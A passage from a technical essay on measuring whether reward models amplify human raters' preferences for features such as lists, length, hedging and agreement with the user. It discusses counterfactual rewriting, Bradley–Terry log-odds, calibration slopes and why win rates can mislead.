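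The first assumption can fail for features such as list formatting. A language model that turns prose into a list may also add headings and bold text, but it is unlikely to add them when it turns a list into prose. Suppose that a list truly raises the reward by 0.3, that the other changes made when writing a list add 0.2, and that the other changes made when writing prose add 0.05. RATE's estimate will then be 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.45 instead of 0.3. Rewriting twice can't remove this error, because every list version in the comparison comes from a request for a list and every prose version from a request for prose.

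The assumption also fails if the rewriter's changes accumulate, because one of the two versions has been rewritten twice and the other only once. If the second pass adds 0.1 to the reward, it raises the ATT by 0.1, because there the version with the feature is the one rewritten twice, and it lowers the ATU by 0.1. These errors cancel in the ATE only when half of the original responses have the feature. A difference between the ATT and the ATU might therefore come only from the second pass.

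The second assumption fails when the reward model's response to the feature depends on something the rewriter changes. Suppose a list raises the reward by 1.3 points in a messy response, where it brings some order, and by 0.3 in a tidy one. If the original responses are messy and GPT-4o tidies all of them, RATE will estimate the effect as 0.3, although it is 1.3 for the responses in the data set.

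Perfect rewriting would give the restored versions the same distribution of scores as the originals, so comparing the two distributions is a useful check. Reber and colleagues did this for sentiment, using responses from the HH-RLHF preference data, and found that the distribution shifted. Such a shift shows that the rewriter changed something besides the feature, but not whether it made the same changes in both directions.

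Reading the rewrites can reveal other failures. When a response was itself a question, GPT-4o often answered it instead of rewriting it, until Reber and colleagues added an explicit instruction. Some responses had no sentiment to switch, so no estimator can get a meaningful sentiment effect from their rewrites. In a neutral question about whether someone wanted to fold their clothes to the same size, for example, GPT-4o changed the wording to "annoyingly the same size".

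### Testing RATE on known effects

Reber and colleagues checked RATE on cases where they already knew the answer. In their vowel test, they took IMDB film reviews and added typos to the reviews that start with a vowel, in an increasing share of the words. The true effect of starting with a vowel on the reward from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 should be about zero however many typos there are. As the typos increased, the mean gap and the single-rewrite estimate both became more negative, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

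This is a favourable case for RATE. GPT-4o corrects typos almost every time, in both directions, so the first assumption holds almost automatically. Changing the first word of a review also requires little other editing.

Their length test is harder, because lengthening a text and shortening it are quite different tasks. They replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a review is positive, which should respond very little to length. They then built eleven data sets of about 9,100 reviews each, ranging from one where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one where every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The mean gap grew as length and sentiment became more correlated. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but the single-rewrite estimate drifted further below zero as the correlation rose, while RATE's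 did not. In the last data set, a regression could not have separated length from sentiment, because the two coincide in every review. Rewriting still works there, since it creates the long negative reviews that the data lack.

The length test still gives little evidence of how well RATE handles changes in content or formatting. Most of what GPT-4o adds when it lengthens a review probably doesn't affect a sentiment classifier's score, but it might affect a reward model's.

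In a third test, they estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using 5,148 responses from HelpSteer, a data set with human ratings of several qualities. They varied how often the helpful responses were also complex. The mean gap increased with this correlation, while RATE's estimate changed much less. The true effect is unknown, and an estimate can be constant but wrong. For example, if the rewriter always makes other improvements worth 0.15 points when it makes a response more helpful, RATE's estimate will be 0.15 too high in every data set.

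Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to several leading reward models. The mean gap was much larger than the RATE estimate for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller for sentiment. They suggest that the "length bias" in earlier reports may mainly result from comparing responses that also differed in other ways. One of the models, from the company NCSOFT, was meant to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. Its improvement on length was smaller by RATE's estimate than by the mean gap, and it may have started to penalise complexity. The RATE estimates depend on how GPT-4o lengthens an answer when told to change nothing else. It could add useful detail or repetition, and a reward model might reasonably treat these differently.

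### Editing by rule

Software can also edit responses by fixed rules, which avoids unrequested polishing. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that strip out headings, bold formatting, bullets and numbering, delete repeated sentences and filler, and replace flattering or overconfident phrases with neutral ones. Edits to mathematical answers must keep every number, and edits to programming answers leave the code unchanged except for obvious or verbose comments. An edit is valid only if its token overlap with the original is at least 55% for ordinary text, 75% for code and 85% for mathematics.

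They edit only the chosen response in each preference pair and keep the rejected one as it was. The size of the change in margin is

$$\Delta = \big|\,[R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{rejected})] - [R(\text{edited}) - R(\text{rejected})]\,\big| = \big|R(\text{chosen}) - R(\text{edited})\big|$$

The paper's sensitivity score is the average of $\Delta$ over a response's edits, plus a penalty for each edit that makes the response score lower than the rejected one.

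This score is not a counterfactual sensitivity in the sense used above, because the absolute value removes the sign. If removing bullets lowers the reward by 0.5 for half of the responses and raises it by 0.5 for the other half, the average effect of bullets is zero, but the average $\Delta$ is 0.5. An analyst who compared that 0.5 with a label effect could wrongly conclude that the model amplifies bullets, when on average it doesn't favour them. Keeping the sign solves this and gives an ATT for chosen responses, since the rules only remove features and are applied only to chosen responses.

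Liu and colleagues used the scores to make reward models more robust. They recomputed the scores during training and gave less weight to pairs with high sensitivity. With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised accuracy on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of reward models, from 41.3% to 50.0%. This is evidence that the method improves robustness, but it doesn't show that the original model amplified any feature, because they didn't estimate how strongly the labels favoured the features. When they instead computed the scores once, before training, and kept them fixed, overall accuracy was 66.4%, compared with 69.0% for ordinary training. Scores computed before training can become outdated because a model's sensitivity can change a lot during training, so researchers should measure the finished reward model.

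Rules are repeatable and easy to inspect, but they also have side effects. Deleting the bullets from a list can leave sentence fragments, and the reward model may score the response lower for bad prose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their edits may occasionally remove useful information or leave part of the targeted feature in place. Rules are also better at removing features than adding them. No simple rule can turn three paragraphs of argument into a sensible list, so rewriting with a language model may be the only practical way to estimate the ATU.

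Some of the change in a score may be unrelated to the feature. *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark of edited inputs, reports that leading reward models are brittle even when the edits preserve the meaning of a response, or at least don't change which response is better. Whichever editor is used, it helps to include edits that leave the feature alone, such as a paraphrase that keeps the list. If paraphrases change the score as much as removing the list does, the measured effect may not be due to the list. Paraphrases are an imperfect control, though, because those written by language models aren't strictly guaranteed to be equivalent to the original.

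Researchers should also be careful about reusing counterfactual pairs made for training. Srivastava and colleagues had a language model improve or worsen one quality of a response at a time, such as its factual accuracy, and they acknowledge that other properties may change too. They then kept mainly the pairs on which an existing reward model was uncertain or wrong. This filter makes sense for training, but an average over the pairs it keeps wouldn't represent how the reward model treats ordinary responses.

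### Holding correctness fixed

If the questions have known answers, researchers can vary the style of a response and keep its correctness the same. Fein and colleagues did this with an older reward model based on the language model DeBERTa and four recent ones from Skywork and the Allen Institute for AI.

To test length, they used school mathematics problems from the GSM8K data set. Each problem had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a correct answer of similar length (171 words) and a verbose version of the correct answer (477 words). A reward model that rewards only correctness should score the verbose correct answer above the wrong one as often as it does the shorter correct answer. The last column of the table instead gives the rank correlation between reward and length in RewardBench 2, a benchmark that covers many kinds of prompt.

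| Reward model | Picks concise correct answer | Picks verbose correct answer | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |

On mathematics problems, DeBERTa barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones of similar length, but it picked the correct answer 83.7% of the time when that answer was also much longer. The four recent models did worse when the correct answer was verbose, so they seem to penalise verbosity. Yet all four have a positive correlation between reward and length, which on its own would suggest that they favour long responses.

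Part of the explanation may be that the correlations pool different prompts, and some prompts may get both long answers and high scores. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 responses to the same AlpacaEval prompt, the correlation between reward and length averaged only 0.10 in magnitude across the five models. Longer responses may also contain more useful material in open-ended tasks, whereas tripling the length of a mathematics solution mostly adds padding. A language model produced each verbose version in a single rewrite, so some of the penalty could be for repetition or new mistakes.

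To test hedging, they put the phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. This is an edit by rule and leaves the answer itself untouched. When the correct answer carried the phrase and the wrong one didn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Hedging usually lowered the score of wrong answers too, when arguably it should raise it. On the GSM8K questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. (The AllenAI model was an exception on one of the four data sets, where it preferred the hedged version of wrong answers 62.6% of the time.)

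The sycophancy test changed only the prompt. Whether a response agrees with the user depends partly on what the user said, so adding "I think the answer is..." to the question changes the feature while the response stays the same. The test used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored the user's answer between 23.7% (Skywork-Qwen-8B) and 63.3% (DeBERTa) of the time.

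Some of those switches may not be sycophancy. The filter keeps only questions the model initially answered correctly, so anything that disturbs the scores can only make the results worse. The tests where the user suggested the correct answer give some idea of how large this effect is. DeBERTa had chosen correctly on all of these questions before, but it chose the correct answer only 60.2% of the time after the user suggested it. Sycophancy can't explain the other 39.8%, because those switches went against the user's suggestion. The AllenAI model switched away from correct suggestions only 0.4% of the time, so its 58.3% rate of choosing wrong suggestions is much better evidence of sycophancy.

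The same group also found that the order of the options in a question affects the scores. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the other four models tended to favour the first. The group also reported weak correlations between rewards and how typical a response is of a particular language model's writing. Their average size was about 0.1, though some were between 0.2 and 0.4. These correlations are observational, so they could partly reflect differences in quality between the language models.

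### Sensitivity without a label benchmark

Fein and colleagues judge reward models by a standard in which a correct answer should win at any length and a wrong answer should do better if it admits doubt. This is sensible for finding faults, but a reward model that matched its labels faithfully would violate the standard if the raters had marked down hedged answers. Fein and colleagues didn't measure the effects in the labels, so the 22.6-point drop could be inherited from the labels or amplified by the reward model.

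The penalty for verbosity is a good example, because it may come from the training data. The developers of the four recent models curated their preference pairs to remove the preference for long responses, and Fein and colleagues suggest that such efforts can overcorrect. If verbose responses in the curated pairs lose more often than their content deserves, the label effect of verbosity is negative and the models may have learned it accurately. If the curation only balanced the lengths, the label effect is close to zero and the labels don't account for the penalty. Anyone with access to the curated pairs could measure the label effect to find out which happened.

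A low sensitivity is also hard to interpret by itself. The accuracy-only reward model from the start of this section has a counterfactual sensitivity of zero for lists. Raters in the running example mildly prefer lists, with a conditional label effect of 0.14, so the model attenuates their preference even though its mean gap is 0.6.

An analyst needs to measure the label effect for all but a few features. For example, the analyst can safely assume that no rater cared whether a response started with a vowel, so the label effect is about zero when other properties are equal.

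## How can the two effects be put on one scale?

The label effect is calculated from counts of choices, while the model effect is a difference between scores. The running example compared a label effect of 0.14 with a model effect of 0.5, which assumes that both use the same units. They do if the reward model's margins are log-odds, as the Bradley–Terry model implies, but a trained reward model's margins may only approximate log-odds.

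### Why a margin is a log-odds

Solving the Bradley–Terry formula for the margin, with $P$ as the probability of choosing A over B, gives

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

so every margin is a predicted log-odds.

Training moves these predictions towards the raters' actual choice rates. Let $p$ be the probability that raters choose A, and $q$ the probability that the reward model predicts. Averaged over many labels, the loss for this pair is

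$$-p\ln q - (1-p)\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the margin is $q - p$, so the loss is lowest when $q = p$, where the margin equals the log-odds of the labels. The faithful reward model is the one that reaches this minimum on every pair at once. Shapira and colleagues prove that a reward model with unlimited data and complete freedom to choose its scores will do this if some set of scores can fit all the preferences.

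In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) quantify circular preferences that no set of scores can fit. If raters choose response 1 over 2, 2 over 3, and 3 over 1, each with probability 2/3, each choice has log-odds of 0.69, and the log-odds around the loop add up to 2.08. The differences between a reward model's scores around a loop always add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once. A reward model can also fail because it can't distinguish two responses, so it gives them the same score and predicts 50% whatever the raters chose. Dong and colleagues show that a richer internal representation reduces this second error but exposes the model to more loops.

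When raters differ, $p$ is the choice rate of the whole group. If half of them choose the list version 90% of the time and the other half choose it 50% of the time, the group rate is 70% and the faithful margin is 0.85, which is lower than the average of the raters' own log-odds (1.10). Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. A small margin may therefore mean that raters care little about lists, or that they have strong but opposing preferences.

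The form of the labels also matters, because many developers reduce several votes on a pair to one majority label. In the earlier example, majority voting turned a 60% choice rate into 64.8%, which raises the faithful margin from 0.41 to 0.61. An analyst who computes the label effect from individual votes would therefore measure 50% amplification in a model that has fitted its training labels perfectly.

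Some reward models don't use Bradley–Terry. The Gaussian models that Fang and colleagues study predict a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Doubling all the means and standard deviations leaves every predicted choice unchanged, so the difference between two means has no fixed unit. A difference of 1 with standard deviations of 1 gives a predicted choice rate of 76%, and so does a difference of 2 with standard deviations of 2. For these models, the analyst should compute the predicted probability and then take its log-odds.

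### The mixed-pair bias statistic

Shapira and colleagues use log-odds to summarise how strongly raters favour responses that agree with a user's false belief. For a prompt $x$, they define the mixed-pair bias statistic as

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P_x(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}{1 - P_x(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_0)}\right]$$

Here $y_1$ is a random response that agrees with the user and $y_0$ is a random response that corrects the user. If raters choose an agreeing response over one correction 80% of the time and over another 40% of the time, the log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41. With equal weights, $B$ is their average, 0.49. The same definition works for any other yes-or-no feature, such as whether a response contains a list. $B$ is a marginal label effect because the definition doesn't hold any other property of the responses fixed.

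Their Theorem 4 concerns a reward model fitted with unlimited data to preferences that the Bradley–Terry model can represent exactly. Such a model gives agreeing responses a higher average reward than corrections if and only if $B$ is positive. The proof also shows that the gap in average reward equals $B$, which is more useful for measuring amplification. If a real reward model has a gap of 0.8 where $B$ is 0.49, the excess of 0.31 must come from something the theorem's assumptions exclude, such as limited data or the way the model learns.

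Theorem 5 covers preferences that the reward model doesn't match exactly. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute difference between the raters' choice probability and the model's predicted probability across mixed pairs. Suppose also that all of these probabilities lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Then

$$\text{gap in average reward} \;\ge\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}$$

If the predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average and every probability lies between 10% and 90%, the last term is 0.02/0.09, or about 0.22. A $B$ of 0.49 then guarantees a gap of at least 0.27. If some probabilities go down to 1%, the last term grows to about 2, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful, because a tiny error in probability near 0% or 100% is a large error in log-odds.

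The same reasoning gives an upper limit of $B$ plus the last term. The reasoning doesn't depend on how the reward model was trained, so it applies to real Bradley–Terry reward models. In the 10%-to-90% case, a model whose predictions are off by 2 points on average can't have a gap more than 0.22 above $B$.

$B$ and the reward gap can even have opposite signs if the error has no limit. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which an agreeing response beats one correction 98% of the time, that correction beats a second one 94% of the time, and the second correction beats the agreeing response 64% of the time. $B$ is 0.316, but the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model has a reward gap of −0.066. The 98% comparison accounts for the positive $B$. Across all mixed pairs in the example, raters choose the agreeing response only 48.4% of the time.

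The fitted model reproduces that 48.4% because it minimizes the loss. At the minimum, raising the scores of all agreeing responses by the same small amount can't improve the fit, so the average predicted probability across mixed pairs must equal the actual choice rate. Average probabilities are therefore a more reliable benchmark than average log-odds when preferences are inconsistent.

They are also easier to estimate. Calculating $B$ requires the choice probability for every pair, but most data sets have only one label per pair. The observed choice rate for each pair is then 0% or 100%, and its log-odds are infinite. Analysts with single labels therefore need a label regression or a comparison of average probabilities.

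### Constants that differ between prompts

Preference labels don't determine the constant that a reward model adds to every score for a given prompt, such as the 2 points for travel plans that distorted the mean gap for lists. These constants can also change the coefficient when raw scores are regressed on features, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*. Using margins removes the constants.

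Another option is to subtract each prompt's average score, as Shapira and colleagues do. This is safe in their design, which has 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt, but it can mislead when the mix varies between prompts. Suppose a reward model adds exactly 1 point for a list. One prompt has three responses with lists and one without, and another has one with a list and three without. After centring, the four list responses average 0.375 and the other four average −0.375, so the pooled gap is 0.75 instead of 1. Centring has removed part of the list effect along with the constant differences between prompts. Averaging the differences within each prompt gives the correct gap of 1.

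### Overconfidence and the calibration slope

A reward model can rank two responses correctly and still overestimate the probability that the better one is preferred. If each training pair has one label, the loss on that pair keeps falling however large the margin in favor of the preferred response becomes. A model that can fit individual pairs closely may therefore give new pairs margins that are too large.

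A reward model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often raters choose each response. Among pairs where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, raters choose that response 70% of the time. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) measured how far reward models depart from this on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models also tended to be more accurate. Their measure, the expected calibration error, averages the absolute gap between predictions and outcomes, so overconfidence and underconfidence can produce the same score. They also compared predictions with the benchmark's answers, not with the labels the models were trained on.

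To measure the direction and size of the problem, an analyst can fit a logistic regression to held-out pairs from the same source as the training data:

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ preferred})}{P(B \text{ preferred})} = a + s\,(r_A - r_B)$$

The coefficient $s$ is the calibration slope. A slope of 1 means the margins are about the right size overall, and a slope of 0.5 means they are about twice as large as the labels warrant. The pairs must be new to the model, since a model that has memorised its training labels will look well calibrated, or even underconfident, on the training pairs. The order of the two responses must be shuffled, as in the label regression.

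*WildReward* (2026), which trains reward models on users' conversations with chatbots, uses the same equation to turn margins into probabilities. Its models learn through ordinal regression, which predicts ordered grades, so there is no reason to expect their raw margins to be log-odds. The paper then reports the calibration error of the converted probabilities. This error doesn't measure uniform inflation, because the fitted slope has already removed it.

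*InfAlign* (2024) uses "miscalibrated" in another sense, unrelated to labels, for a reward model whose score for a response differs from that response's rank among 100 responses to the same prompt. A reward model that faithfully reflects its labels could easily fail that test.

In the running example, a faithful reward model has a list effect of 0.14 and an accuracy effect of 1.24. Doubling every margin raises these effects to 0.29 and 2.48. The predicted choice rate for the list response then rises from 80% to 94% when it is more accurate, and falls from 25% to 10% when it is less accurate. The ratio of the list effect to the accuracy effect stays at about 0.12 because the inflation is uniform, with no selective amplification. The slope matters because the ratio does not reveal this inflation. The table adds two models that do overvalue lists relative to accuracy, and gives the slope each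 would have if the example's 1,000 labels were held-out data.

| Reward model | List effect | Accuracy effect | Ratio | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0.14 | 1.24 | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| Every margin doubled | 0.29 | 2.48 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Only the list effect raised | 0.50 | 1.24 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| List effect raised, accuracy effect lowered | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.43 | 1.47 |

Multiplying a model's effects by its slope puts them on the scale of the labels. For the doubled model, this recovers the original 0.14 and 1.24. For the model in the third row, it gives a list effect of 0.43, still about three times the label effect. The model in the last row is underconfident overall, yet its list effect is about 3.5 times the label effect even before rescaling. A good slope is therefore not evidence against selective amplification.

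A reward model can be calibrated overall and still misjudge the effect of a feature, because calibration pools pairs with similar predictions. Thies and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast of a 30% chance of rain in two equally common situations. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecast is right on average but wrong in both situations. Similarly, a reward model's 70% predictions might be correct 60% of the time when they favour a response with a list and 80% of the time when they don't.

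Adding the feature to the calibration regression can reveal this. With both the margin and the list difference as predictors, the model in the third row gets a slope of exactly 1 and a list coefficient of −0.36. The coefficient is negative because the model's list effect is too large (0.14 − 0.50 = −0.36). The doubled model gets a slope of 0.5 and a list coefficient of zero.

The slope can fall below 1 even when no effect is inflated. If a reward model weights every feature as the labels do but also makes random errors, some of its large margins will be flukes, which lowers the slope. Multiplying by the slope would then shrink a list effect of 0.14 that already matched the labels, and in another model it could hide real amplification. It's better to report the effects both before and after rescaling.

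### When the overall scale matters

Uniform inflation doesn't change which response scores highest, so it makes no difference to a developer who generates several responses and keeps the best one. It does matter in the usual form of RLHF, where a penalty discourages the chatbot from moving too far from its starting behaviour. With penalty strength $\beta$, the ideal trained policy produces each response with probability proportional to

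$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$. Suppose a chatbot initially uses lists in 20% of its answers, lists are unrelated to anything else the reward model values, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A list effect of 0.14 would raise the share of answers with lists to about 50%, and the doubled effect of 0.29 would raise it to about 82%.

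The developer can undo the doubling by doubling $\beta$ or by rescaling the rewards before training, but can't correct selective amplification with any single number. If the reward model gives 0.5 for lists and 1.24 for accuracy, a $\beta$ large enough to bring lists back to their proper influence would also reduce the influence of accuracy.

### The log-odds of an average

Even with a perfectly calibrated model, an analyst can create amplification by averaging in the wrong order. Suppose that a list adds 1 to the log-odds of being chosen, and that accuracy adds or subtracts 2. The list response is more accurate in half of the pairs and less accurate in the other half, so accuracy is not a confounder. A faithful reward model has margins of 3 and −1:

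| List response is | Faithful margin | List chosen |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 3 | 95.3% |
| Less accurate | −1 | 26.9% |
| Average | 1 | 61.1% |

The log-odds of 61.1% is 0.45. The reward model has not amplified the preference for lists, but an analyst who compares its mean margin of 1 with this label effect of 0.45 will report that the model has more than doubled the preference.

Statisticians call this property of log-odds non-collapsibility. It arises because the logistic curve flattens near 0% and 100%. *Making apples from oranges*, a paper on medical statistics, explains that an odds ratio changes when the analyst adds a covariate that predicts the outcome, even in an ideal randomised trial with no confounding. The change is larger when the covariate is stronger. In an example from *Conditional average treatment effect estimation with marginally constrained models* (2022), a treatment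 adds 1 to everyone's log-odds, and two groups of equal size start with log-odds 2 apart. The effect measured on the whole population is 0.79. In the list example, the groups start 4 apart and the effect shrinks to 0.45.

A weighted average of odds ratios won't fix this. Huitfeldt, Stensrud and Suzuki (2016) show in *On the collapsibility of measures of effect in the counterfactual causal framework* that suitable weights exist for combining differences or ratios of probabilities across groups, but no such general weights exist for odds ratios.

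According to *Rothman diagrams* (2023), a paper on the geometry of these measures, non-collapsibility can shrink an effect towards zero but never reverse it. However, when a feature's effect varies between pairs, the average log-odds can have the opposite sign from the overall effect. If raters choose 90% of agreeing responses with probability 60% and the other 10% with probability 1%, they choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds is −0.09. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however close the overall choice rate is to 100%. A faithful reward model would then give agreeing responses a lower average score, and an analyst who compared that score with the overall choice rate would wrongly report that the model had reversed the raters' preference.

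There are two sound comparisons. An analyst who has measured accuracy can compare the conditional effects, which are 1 for both the labels and the faithful model. Otherwise, the analyst can convert each margin into a probability, average the probabilities over the same mixed pairs, and take the log-odds of the average. The faithful model then has an average probability of 61.1% and log-odds of 0.45, the same as the labels. This second comparison is marginal, so it can still miss a model that overvalues lists and undervalues accuracy.

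### How large is the change in the feature?

The two effects also need to be expressed in the same unit. A label regression might report the effect of 100 extra words, while a test with edited responses reports the effect of the whole edit. Suppose that 100 words add 0.10 to the log-odds in the labels, that responses in the training pairs differ by 60 words on average, and that the editor adds 300. If the reward model has learned the same effect and is also linear, the edit raises its score by 0.30. That is five times the 0.06 expected from a 60-word difference, but both figures equal 0.10 per 100 words.

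Dividing by the number of words works only if each word counts equally. Raters may welcome the first 100 extra words and be indifferent to the next 200. A faithful reward model would then add less than 0.30 for 300 extra words, so one that adds 0.30 has amplified length, but dividing by the number of words would not reveal it. The verbose mathematics answers that Fein and colleagues tested were about 300 words longer than the concise ones, and few natural pairs may differ by that much when both answers are correct. Testing edits of a size common in the preference pairs is safer.

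Yes-or-no features have the same problem. A "list" may be three bullets at the end of an answer or an entire answer in bullets, and a language model asked to add a list may write a much longer one than a typical writer would. Counting the bullets, or measuring the share of the text inside the list, shows the difference.

Many regressions report effects per standard deviation. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French site for comparing chatbots, and found that one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 19.0% higher odds of winning (0.17 in log-odds), holding the other formatting features and the chatbots' identities fixed. To compare this with a reward model test that bolds one phrase, an analyst needs to know how many bold phrases make up a standard deviation. If it were eight, the label effect of one phrase would be about 0.02 in log-odds.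 The paper also tested whether formatting features reinforce one another and found no evidence that they do, which gives some support to adding their separate effects when an edit changes several at once.

The calibration slope is needed to tell how large an effect a given number of reward points represents. In one experiment, Lamparth and colleagues subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens in a response. If the reward model's points were log-odds, a 4-point penalty would divide the odds of being chosen by about 55, but the actual effect depends on the slope.

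### Choosing an effect size

Log-odds per stated unit is the most direct measure, but researchers often prefer measures that are easier to compare across features or models. Each of these can fail in a different way.

A **standardised effect** is the effect per unit multiplied by the feature's standard deviation. This puts length and lists on one scale, but the result depends on how much the feature varies in the data. If a list adds 0.4 in both the labels and the reward model, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in the training pairs and 0.8 in the test pairs, the standardised effects are 0.20 and 0.32. The difference comes entirely from the larger standard deviation in the test pairs. Using the training pairs' standard deviation for both effects avoids this.

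Some researchers also divide by the standard deviation of the reward. This cancels uniform inflation, which may be the aim, but it also makes the list effect depend on everything else that affects the reward. If a model gives no weight to accuracy, its scores vary less, so the same 0.14 for a list looks larger. Correlations have both problems, including those Bharadwaj and colleagues report between their five features and preferences, which average +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people.

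**Average changes in probability** are easy to understand and aren't affected by non-collapsibility. But the same log-odds effect changes the probability a lot near 50% and very little near the extremes. In the running example, a list raises the faithful model's predicted probability by 2.5 percentage points on average. Doubling every margin doubles the list's effect on the score, but the average increase in probability falls to 2.0 points because the doubled accuracy effect pushes most predictions towards 0% or 100%. An analyst using this measure would therefore report attenuation.

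**Ratios to a quality effect**, such as the list effect divided by the accuracy effect, do not change when a reward model inflates all effects by the same factor, so they suit questions about selective amplification. However, a ratio can also rise because the quality effect is too small. A reward model with a list effect of 0.14, which is faithful to the labels, and an accuracy effect of only 0.35 has a ratio of about 0.41, compared with 0.12 in the labels. Lists do have too much influence relative to accuracy in this model, but the cause is its poor recognition of accuracy, so lowering the reward for lists would be the wrong fix. Ratios also become unstable when the quality effect is close to zero, and they change if the label data and the reward-model test measure accuracy differently.

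## Do win rates and correlations exaggerate amplification?

Many tests of reward models report a win rate, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response with the feature. Researchers then compare it with how often people chose that response. This comparison can show strong amplification where there is none. If a rater and a reward model both slightly prefer lists, the rater will still choose the other response almost half of the time, while the reward model will give the list the higher score every time, unless the responses also differ in some other way.

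### How a faithful model reaches 100%

The faithful reward model in the running example adds 0.14 to the reward for a list. In counterfactual pairs that differ only in the list, its margin is always +0.14, so its win rate for lists is 100%. But a margin of 0.14 corresponds to a probability of 53.6%, so the list would win in only 53.6% of the labels. The win rate is 46.4 percentage points higher, even though the model effect equals the label effect exactly.

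Taking a majority vote among raters hardly narrows the gap. If each of three raters chooses the list with probability $p = 0.536$, the majority chooses it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) \approx 0.554$$

or about 55% of the time. It would take roughly 520 raters per pair for the majority to choose the list 95% of the time.

The problem comes from thresholding, which replaces a margin with a choice based on its sign. Thresholding also affects ordinary pairs. Across the 1,000 mixed pairs, the faithful model always picks the more accurate response, so it picks the list in 70% of pairs, while the list is preferred in 63.5% of the labels. The faithful model's average probabilities equal the label rates. The table compares the four reward models from the calibration example.

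| Reward model | Win rate, edited pairs | Average probability, edited pairs | Win rate, mixed pairs | Average probability, mixed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 100% | 53.6% | 70% | 63.5% |
| Every margin doubled | 100% | 57.1% | 70% | 68.9% |
| Only the list effect raised | 100% | 62.2% | 70% | 69.2% |
| List effect raised, accuracy effect lowered | 100% | 62.2% | 100% | 65.2% |

The win rate on edited pairs is the same for all four models, so it can't distinguish the faithful model from the two that overvalue lists. The win rate on mixed pairs doesn't distinguish the first three either. Thresholding can therefore hide a real difference between two reward models or create a false difference between a model and its labels.

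Dong, Schein and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction*, prove a general version of this for classifiers, which are models that assign each case to a category. Choosing the most probable category can over-represent the most common one even when the probabilities are perfectly calibrated. The distortion is greatest when the classifier's only information is the overall frequencies, because it then puts every case in the largest category. Edited pairs come close to this worst case because the two versions differ only in the list.

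They also prove that, for a calibrated classifier, the distortion can't exceed the average probability the classifier gives to the wrong answer. In the running example, this limit is about 34 points on the mixed pairs and almost 50 on the edited pairs. A larger gap would have to come from something besides thresholding, but few gaps will be that large.

Thresholding is reasonable when the aim is to predict individual choices. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) shows that even the most accurate possible classifier over-predicts the more common class when its inputs are only weakly predictive, and that correcting this would reduce accuracy. In one of the paper's cases, 75% of examples belong to one class and the inputs barely separate the classes. The best classifier then predicts the common class about 99% of the time, but it would be a mistake to read that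 99% as the strength of a preference.

### Consistency and strength

Real reward models rarely give the same margin in every edited pair. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the win rate is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{mean margin}}{\text{standard deviation of the margins}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A mean margin of 0.14 gives a win rate of 92% if the standard deviation is 0.1, 61% if it is 0.5 and 56% if it is 1. The win rate thus measures how consistently the model favours lists. Doubling every margin doubles both the mean and the standard deviation, so the win rate stays the same.

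Random improvements and mistakes introduced by a rewriter also move the win rate towards 50%, because they make the margins vary more without changing the average effect of the list. Two studies of the same reward model could therefore report quite different win rates because one used a better rewriter.

If pairs differ, a reward model that is faithful to its labels can still have a win rate on the opposite side of 50% from the human rate. For example, if raters choose the list 55% of the time in 60 pairs and 20% of the time in another 40, they choose it 41% of the time overall. A faithful model scores the list higher in each of the first 60 pairs and lower in the other 40, so its win rate for the list is 60%.

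### Correlations with choices

Correlations between a feature and a reward model's choices have the same problem. The correlation here uses $\Delta f$ from the label regression and codes the choice as 1 for A and −1 for B. With the order shuffled, it equals $2p - 1$ across mixed pairs, where $p$ is the rate at which the list wins. The correlation is 0.07 for the labels and 1.00 for the faithful model's choices on the edited pairs, and 0.27 and 0.40 on the 1,000 mixed pairs.

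The correlation also depends on how many pairs are mixed. If a share $m$ of all pairs is mixed and $\Delta f$ is 0 in the rest, the correlation becomes

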